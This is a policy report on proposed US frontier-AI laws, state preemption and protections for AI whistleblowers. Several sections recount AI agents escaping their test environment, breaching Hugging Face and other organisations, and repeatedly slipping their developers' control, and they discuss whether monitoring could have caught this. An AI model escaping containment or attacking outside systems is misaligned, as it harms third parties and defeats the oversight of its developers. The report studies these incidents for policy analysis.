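An official who wasn't sure could order an extra assessment by an independent verification organization. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to give the organization unredacted records and access to their staff. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The assessors could use the engineer's letter to identify the exact result to look for, but the bill set no deadline for finishing an extra assessment.

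The July bill also defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws, because any loss of control over a model would count, even if it hurt nobody. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack within 72 hours.

But the bill did much less to help an insider's warning reach the government. Members of the public could report critical safety incidents confidentially to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have to review reports from developers but could ignore those from the public. A test result missing from a safety file isn't an incident under the bill's definition, so the engineer's letter might not qualify. The bill also dropped the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft.

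The commerce secretary's emergency orders would become the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials gave that reason for another directive like the one against Fable 5, the company could have a court block it. Whether the government acted on the engineer's warning would then depend heavily on one cabinet member, whom the president can fire.

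### What California would have lost

The July bill would have barred states from enforcing any law that imposed "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The clause had no expiry date, unlike the preemption in the June draft.

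In California, the bill would have overridden the state duty first. SB 53's requirements on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports all fall within the three areas. California could have argued that SB 53's duties weren't "new", because they had been in force since January, or that the duty to follow a framework was not a disclosure rule. But the sponsors named SB 53 as a target in their summary, which would have made the first argument hard to win.

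The July bill would have replaced these duties with similar federal ones. Its preemption clause had no delayed start, but developers would have had up to a year to publish a framework that met federal requirements, so the engineer might have had no enforceable framework to cite in the meantime. The federal duty to publish a transparency report would have applied sooner, and the bill prohibited knowingly giving a false impression of a model's risk assessments in that report. But the company could have waited until the day it released the model to publish the report.

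California's attorney general would have lost the power to seek fines under SB 53, but he could have signed up to enforce the federal duties instead. The federal fines could have been larger, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

But the federal government could have taken over the case. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's lawsuit would have had to stop while the federal one continued. A federal settlement could then have ended the matter, so an administration that wanted to protect a developer from California's lawsuit could have sued the developer itself and settled cheaply. State officials would have kept their power to enforce the law but lost much of their independence from the president, which is the main advantage they have now.

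The bill's savings clause preserved general laws that don't target AI developers, along with state laws protecting children, laws on how businesses and customers use AI, and rules on a state's own purchases. California's consumer protection case against OpenAI would therefore probably have survived. A developer might still have challenged an order in such a case that required new disclosures about catastrophic risk.

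SB 53's whistleblower section would probably have survived preemption, because protecting an employee from retaliation is not a disclosure rule, but employees could still have lost protection. Once California could no longer enforce a company's duty to publish or follow a framework, an engineer who reported a breach of that duty might no longer have been reporting a violation. Only a report of catastrophic danger would clearly have remained protected.

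A federal duty could have filled part of this gap, because California's general whistleblower statute also protects reports of federal violations. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets would have applied too. The engineer's position therefore depends less on whether Congress preempts SB 53 than on what replaces it, and the 2025 moratorium included no replacement.

### The draft that Anthropic circulated

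In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and called its proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Like the July FRONTIER Act, the draft would have required outside evaluators to assess developers and would have preempted state laws on frontier AI, while preserving state laws on subjects such as child safety. Evaluators would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

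The two bills differed most on what Commerce could do next. The July bill let the secretary block a model and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's draft would have required Commerce to persuade a federal court first. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would have decided every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the company, its users and the public.

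Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators could certify themselves, so they would compete to offer companies "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. The draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

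Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, since the government had forced the company's newest models off the market in June without a hearing. A president who could halt any model on a cabinet member's word could use that power to punish a critic. Hashim, who is otherwise harsh about the draft, says its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research are better than the July bill's.

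These are good reasons to give companies a quick and fair appeal, but not to make the government win its case before it can act, at least when the danger is a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Commerce would have had ten days to obtain the engineer's test result, find experts to interpret it and convince a judge.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the promise. Cimino suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints.

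### Three bills that leave stronger state laws alone

By early December, members of Congress had made three major frontier AI proposals, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In July, even a bill with three Democratic sponsors would have preempted SB 53.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
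|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Chamber | House | Senate | House |
| Regulator | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Power to block a model | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval before release | Commerce secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders |
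| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The revised FRONTIER Act keeps the July bill's reliance on outside verification but no longer overrides stronger state laws. It sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three. The revision also cost the bill its Republican lead sponsor. Trahan says she is still talking with Obernolte, but he hasn't formally joined the new version. (One Democratic sponsor of the July bill, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face hack, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.)

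Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a full licensing system for advanced models. Schiff had argued in September for requiring "truly independent monitors" within AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

Under the July FRONTIER Act, if the commerce secretary couldn't decide whether to believe the engineer, the company would release the model on schedule. MONITOR's licensing system would require the company to get approval first, so an official who wanted more time could delay the release by waiting. This would probably help an insider with ten days more than any other change in the three bills.

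Critics of licensing usually object that the delay also keeps safe and useful products off the market. Licensing may also favor large companies, because they can best afford the process. It helps only if officials are willing to refuse a license. A regulator under pressure from the White House might approve the engineer's model quickly, and the company could then cite the approval as proof that the model was safe.

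The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

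The federal testing center would gain powers that no other bill would give it. It could limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grew and require companies to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that the center could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. This would be an enormous change for the center, which would also need a far larger budget to place evaluators inside every leading developer.

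Those evaluators would be well placed to follow up the engineer's letter, because they could look for the missing result themselves without having to trust either the engineer or the company. The sponsors also want the bill to be "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The engineer could therefore still report a violation of SB 53 in California.

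Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in March 2027, the evaluators might not have to be in place until September 2028. The commerce secretary would get the emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, but would have little information for deciding when to use it until the evaluators were in place. During that time, insiders' reports would matter more than usual.

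All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. They would give a federal body much more legal authority than it has now, but couldn't give it the political backing to use that authority. A commission would have the same problem, because the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* suggests that the president could fire its members too. The bills leave stronger state laws in force, so state officials could still act if Commerce refused.

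### Protecting the person who speaks

Other proposals would protect AI workers who report dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment is the protections' best chance of reaching a vote.

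The bill would protect an employee who reported a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. The employee would need to reasonably believe the danger existed but would not have to be right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the standard suits AI because many of its most serious risks aren't yet illegal. They give the example of an employee who had realized before the Hugging Face hack that an OpenAI model could escape its test environment. It is unclear whether that employee could have safely warned the government under current law.

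The standard comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have experience with it. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The engineer's letter should do well on these factors because it names a model, a test result and a release date ten days away. A general prediction that AI will kill everyone by the end of the decade might be substantial but would probably not be specific enough.

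Under the bill, employees could report to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, to Congress, or to a supervisor or investigator inside the company. An employee punished for reporting could complain to the Labor Department and later go to federal court. Remedies include reinstatement, twice the lost pay, and compensation for other damage. The bill would also stop companies from using advance agreements to force these disputes into private arbitration. The defense-bill version extends protection to contractors, so it would cover outside testers, whom SB 53 probably leaves out.

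Sayidali and colleagues think the proposals still don't address all the pressures that keep AI workers quiet. One difficulty is proving why an employer acted. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. A right to sue helps only if the employee can show that the report contributed to the firing, and the company holds most of the evidence.

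Federal law gives people immunity for some disclosures of trade secrets, but a new ban on retaliation wouldn't by itself extend that immunity to reports of danger, so a company might still threaten to sue a former employee who had sent the government an internal document. The proposals also lack the financial awards that the SEC offers whistleblowers, which can make up for a lost career.

Congress had enacted neither the bill nor the amendment by early December 2026. If it did enact either one, the new law would protect the engineer but wouldn't give anyone the power to act on the letter. For example, the federal testing center still couldn't demand the missing result, and a congressional committee still couldn't stop the release.

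Whistleblower protection would still help officials who already have power. The FTC could get better evidence of deception if employees weren't afraid to supply it, and a commerce secretary with emergency powers would need informants even more. The July FRONTIER Act created a strong power to stop a model but did not protect the people most likely to know when to use it. A law that protected the engineer and ensured that someone could act on the warning would have to combine Grassley's bill with one of the three that create a regulator.

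### The chances of a new law

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 3, 2027, but every bill the current Congress hasn't passed will expire that day. Trahan, Schiff and Beyer would all have to reintroduce their proposals. Committees would probably be more willing to hold hearings and votes on them, since Democrats will choose the chairs.

A bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then the president's signature. If Trump vetoed it, two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override him. Democrats can't reach either number alone, so a frontier AI law will need Republican votes. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none.

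The president is the larger obstacle, since as of late November he still opposed robust regulation. To enact MONITOR, he would have to sign the kind of mandatory licensing system that his June order expressly ruled out. He may be more open to emergency powers for the commerce secretary, because his administration has already shown it wants to be able to stop a model.

Trump also wants a single national standard that overrides state laws, which only Congress can give him. The obvious deal would combine a federal regulator with preemption, as the July FRONTIER Act did. If Democrats accepted it, the pessimist's premise about state laws could come true under a Congress that favors AI safety. Democrats have less reason to accept it than they did in the summer, because California and other states are now using their powers against developers. Some Republicans would also resist. Maloy, the Republican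 behind the SAFE AI Act, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

Members could also attach AI provisions to a bill the president needs. He might sign a defense bill containing whistleblower protections that he would not have approved separately. He could still veto the bill, as Trump did with the defense bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode that veto within days. Opponents of state AI laws can use the same method, as they tried to in 2025, and Republicans still controlled both houses in early December 2026.

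Whistleblower protection seems the most likely of these proposals to become law. It has sponsors from both parties, costs the government little and doesn't create a regulator for Trump to object to. A federal body with standing power to block frontier models is much less likely while he is president, unless another serious incident changes his mind or he gets preemption in return.

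## What governments did with insider warnings from 2024 to 2026

Congress is unlikely to soon create a power to stop dangerous models, so insiders have to rely on existing government bodies. Employees of frontier developers have been giving public warnings since 2024, and their cases are the best evidence of how those bodies respond. No government body is publicly known to have blocked a release or penalized a developer because an insider asked it to. But in most of these cases, the insider isn't known to have written to a body that could have done either.

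### The 2024 complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" open letter. They complained that sweeping confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking up, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, they wrote, because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. They addressed their demands to the AI companies. No government agency was responsible for answering the letter, and none is known to have acted on it.

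Within weeks, the public learned that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements could illegally discourage staff from reporting concerns to regulators. The SEC has no authority over dangerous models, but it could enforce its own rules, and the whistleblowers had found a possible violation of them.

More than two years later, it is still unclear what the SEC did. The SEC may have investigated and found nothing, or it may never have opened a case. It doesn't normally announce either.

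Members of Congress responded within weeks, after the press covered the story. According to Whistleblowers Blog, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and four other senators wrote to OpenAI after The Washington Post reported that employees thought the company had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. The senators also asked about the employee agreements. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley requested records of changes to the agreements and of any SEC investigation, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of his letter.

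An insider's account can lead a company to admit what it had denied, even without any agency's involvement. Warren and Trahan, two Massachusetts Democrats, wrote in a letter to OpenAI that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft denied this at first and admitted it only after a former OpenAI employee blew the whistle.

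OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company had removed the nondisparagement clauses and the terms that let it cancel employees' vested equity, according to an article reposted by CapEdge. But OpenAI had started backing away from those terms in May, after press coverage of Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and before the complaint to the SEC became public, so the press probably deserves most of the credit. The complaint's main effect on government may have been indirect, since Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act nine months after writing to OpenAI.

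### A restructuring that needed official approval

In 2025, a group of former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, signed a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who oversees charities in the state and could block the company's planned restructuring. OpenAI needed his approval to reduce its nonprofit parent's control. Fortune reported that the company had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment.

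Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, spent months reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan. In September they warned the company that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. In October they let the restructuring go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions, some of them about safety.

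OpenAI needed approval whether or not anyone complained, so the former employees didn't start the review. Other groups also objected to the plan, so it is hard to tell how much this letter influenced the conditions. Still, the case shows that approval powers are useful to insiders, because Bonta and Jennings could get concessions without suing when OpenAI would lose money if they took too long. This power came from charity law, though, and an engineer worried about one model's release can't normally use it.

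### How officials learned of the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet from their test environment on May 26, 2026, according to a letter to the company from Representative Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and again on July 5, but the tests continued. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21, eight weeks after the first breach. No insider is known to have told a government body during those weeks.

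Officials learned what had happened mostly from companies, outside researchers and the press. Common Dreams reported that Casar called for a hearing after an executive at Modal Labs, another company that OpenAI's model had breached, described the incident to Reuters. Outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI how it had failed to notice the posts.

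Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had breached other organizations' systems, according to *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* in Becker's Hospital Review. Twenty-two members of Congress wrote to the company about the incidents.

Officials responded to the Hugging Face attack in the following order:

| Date in 2026 | Official | Action | Time since OpenAI's disclosure | Power to compel an answer |
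|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | Republican chair and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee | Asked OpenAI for a briefing | 10 days | Yes, if the committee issued a subpoena |
| August 10 | Casar and 28 other members of Congress | Asked OpenAI for its logs | 20 days | No |
| August | California's attorney general | Announced a formal investigation | Under six weeks | Yes |
| September 9 | Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat | Sent OpenAI seven sets of questions | 50 days | No |
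| Late September | California's attorney general | Served a subpoena | About nine weeks | Yes |
| Mid-November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI | About 17 weeks | Yes |

*Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) shows that the subcommittee's request was bipartisan. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the briefing. If the company refused, the chair could have pushed for a subpoena, but there is no public sign that he did.

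Casar's August letter shows how little information a member of the minority party can get by asking. He asked how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's reply mentioned earlier activity in May and June but gave no number and named no government agency that the company had informed. Casar called the reply "insufficient" and was similarly unhappy with Anthropic's (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026).

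Bonta, who could use subpoenas, got somewhat further. His office says OpenAI told it that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). But the office accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details and of answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. So even a subpoena may not produce the engineer's missing test result quickly if the company resists.

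OpenAI says it has been open about the incidents, pointing to the technical report it published and the independent one it commissioned. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The suit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A different way of counting could produce a much larger total, but Bonta's request for an order changing how OpenAI operates probably matters more.

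The incidents also changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. In August it urged California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change followed a public embarrassment, and no insider's report is known to have contributed to it.

### Who the summer's whistleblowers were

On September 16, 20 organizations and five individuals urged Senate leaders to pass binding safety standards for AI. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". It didn't name the whistleblowers, so identifying them involves some guesswork.

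The groups almost certainly had Jacob Coxon in mind. He had quit Anthropic after four months, given up his equity and posted his warning about human extinction on September 8, eight days before the letter. Solender names two Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who publicly agreed with him. The groups may also have meant an unnamed OpenAI employee who told Time that incidents related to the Hugging Face attack had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Blumenthal quoted this remark in an official request for a list of every such incident, but he couldn't make OpenAI answer.

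Coxon got much more attention. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described a broader reaction in Congress than earlier warnings from AI companies' staff had received, including from lawmakers who don't often take a strong part in debates about AI. One House Republican called for a special session. But the House had only four more days in session before the November election, and its leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent.

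Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risks. Coxon can't have prompted that bill, because Thune had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

The New York City Council gave Coxon a more formal hearing. Its speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify and asked him to appear on October 5, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Council members were considering a package of bills on AI safeguards. But a city has little power over how a company in San Francisco trains its models, so Coxon would not be speaking to officials who could demand a safety file.

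Coxon's resignation also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a warning from that of an incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision to resign. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter in July calling for slower development. By the time the White House and six companies signed the September accord, officials had heard from insiders, victims and the companies themselves, any of whom could have persuaded them.

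### The warning that stayed inside OpenAI

The closest real case to the engineer's letter began months before the Hugging Face attack, when two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that they needed quick testing to meet the release schedule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, found this account in an October letter from House Democrats, who took it from The New York Times.

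If the account is right, the employees had noticed a specific weakness that turned out to matter. OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This may exaggerate how well the monitors would have done at the time, because companies often test new safeguards on the failure that prompted them. The result still suggests that better monitoring could have given OpenAI a chance to intervene.

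Nothing public suggests that the two employees told a government body. If they had written to Bonta in the spring, he would probably have had the authority to act, because his lawsuit accuses OpenAI of much the same thing, testing dangerous models without proper oversight. SB 53 might also have given them some legal protection, depending on their jobs and on what OpenAI had promised in its safety framework.

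It is much less clear that Bonta would have wanted to act. Nobody had yet heard of AI agents breaking into another company on their own, and a complaint about monitoring during tests might have looked like an ordinary disagreement between engineers and managers. But even without a lawsuit, a letter from the attorney general asking how OpenAI monitored its tests might have made executives reconsider, and it would have taken the state very little effort.

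An ignored warning can also become useful evidence later. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company "disregarded repeated warnings from experts both inside and outside the company", according to the Florida Attorney General's office. But the state was suing over harm that it says had already happened.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported the firings on October 1. The following week the three posted a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They warned that their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in.

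OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not fire employees for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

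The researchers' accounts differ from the company's and, in some details, from one another:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He was the technical contact for that investigation, so talking to METR was part of his job.
- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies ever sharing any.
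- Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had previously needed the access for work, she said, and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the investigation. The researchers might have used disappearing messages to leak secrets or simply to protect their privacy. METR declined to comment on the firings, and OpenAI hasn't published its evidence for firing them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company punished people for speaking up, enforced a reasonable rule, or did some of both.

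Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 may not help them much. It protects reports to certain government officials and certain people inside the company, but not reports to METR. A researcher who had also raised a serious danger with a manager would have a better claim. The three aren't known to have reported anything to a government body before OpenAI fired them, so this isn't a known case of officials ignoring an insider report.

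The firings still matter to government bodies, which depend on evaluators for information. Casar's account of the scale of the attack came from reports on the investigation, including METR's. The investigators had only six days of supervised access and could not examine everything the agents had done, so they needed employees to tell them where to look. If employees now avoid evaluators, Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which plans to question METR, will probably learn less too.

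Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on October 29, about four weeks after the firings. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They set a deadline of November 13, but nobody could penalize OpenAI for missing it. It is unclear whether OpenAI replied, or whether California or any federal agency has looked into the firings.

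### Why the public cases may mislead

These cases are few, and most involve OpenAI. They also come disproportionately from people who went to the press or posted online, often because they had no better option or had tried one that didn't work. Someone who quietly warned an official and got a good response would have little reason to tell a reporter.

Officials don't reveal much either. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Bonta's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. That complaint came from outside the company, but an employee's report would presumably get the same public response. The FTC hasn't said whether an insider helped prompt its investigation. This silence makes the law harder to judge, but it also protects insiders whose employers might otherwise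 identify them.

A successful warning could be even harder to detect. If an official at the federal testing center had called a developer about an engineer's letter, and the company had delayed the release by two weeks to fix the problem, the public would have seen only a late product. Dozens of letters could also be sitting unread in government inboxes. The lack of public success stories, or of public complaints about ignored letters, is therefore weak evidence of whether officials act on insiders' warnings.

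No public case shows an official using compulsory powers on an insider's word alone, before any harm had occurred, which is what the engineer would be asking for. California served its subpoena and filed its suit after an attack that the whole industry knew about. The FTC had opened its inquiry before the attack but sent its document demands afterward.

Better evidence may come by January 1, 2027, when California's attorney general is due to begin reporting on whistleblower disclosures. Even a simple count would help. Zero disclosures would suggest that insiders don't know about the state's hotline or don't trust it. If dozens of employees have used it, insiders warn the government more often than the public cases indicate.
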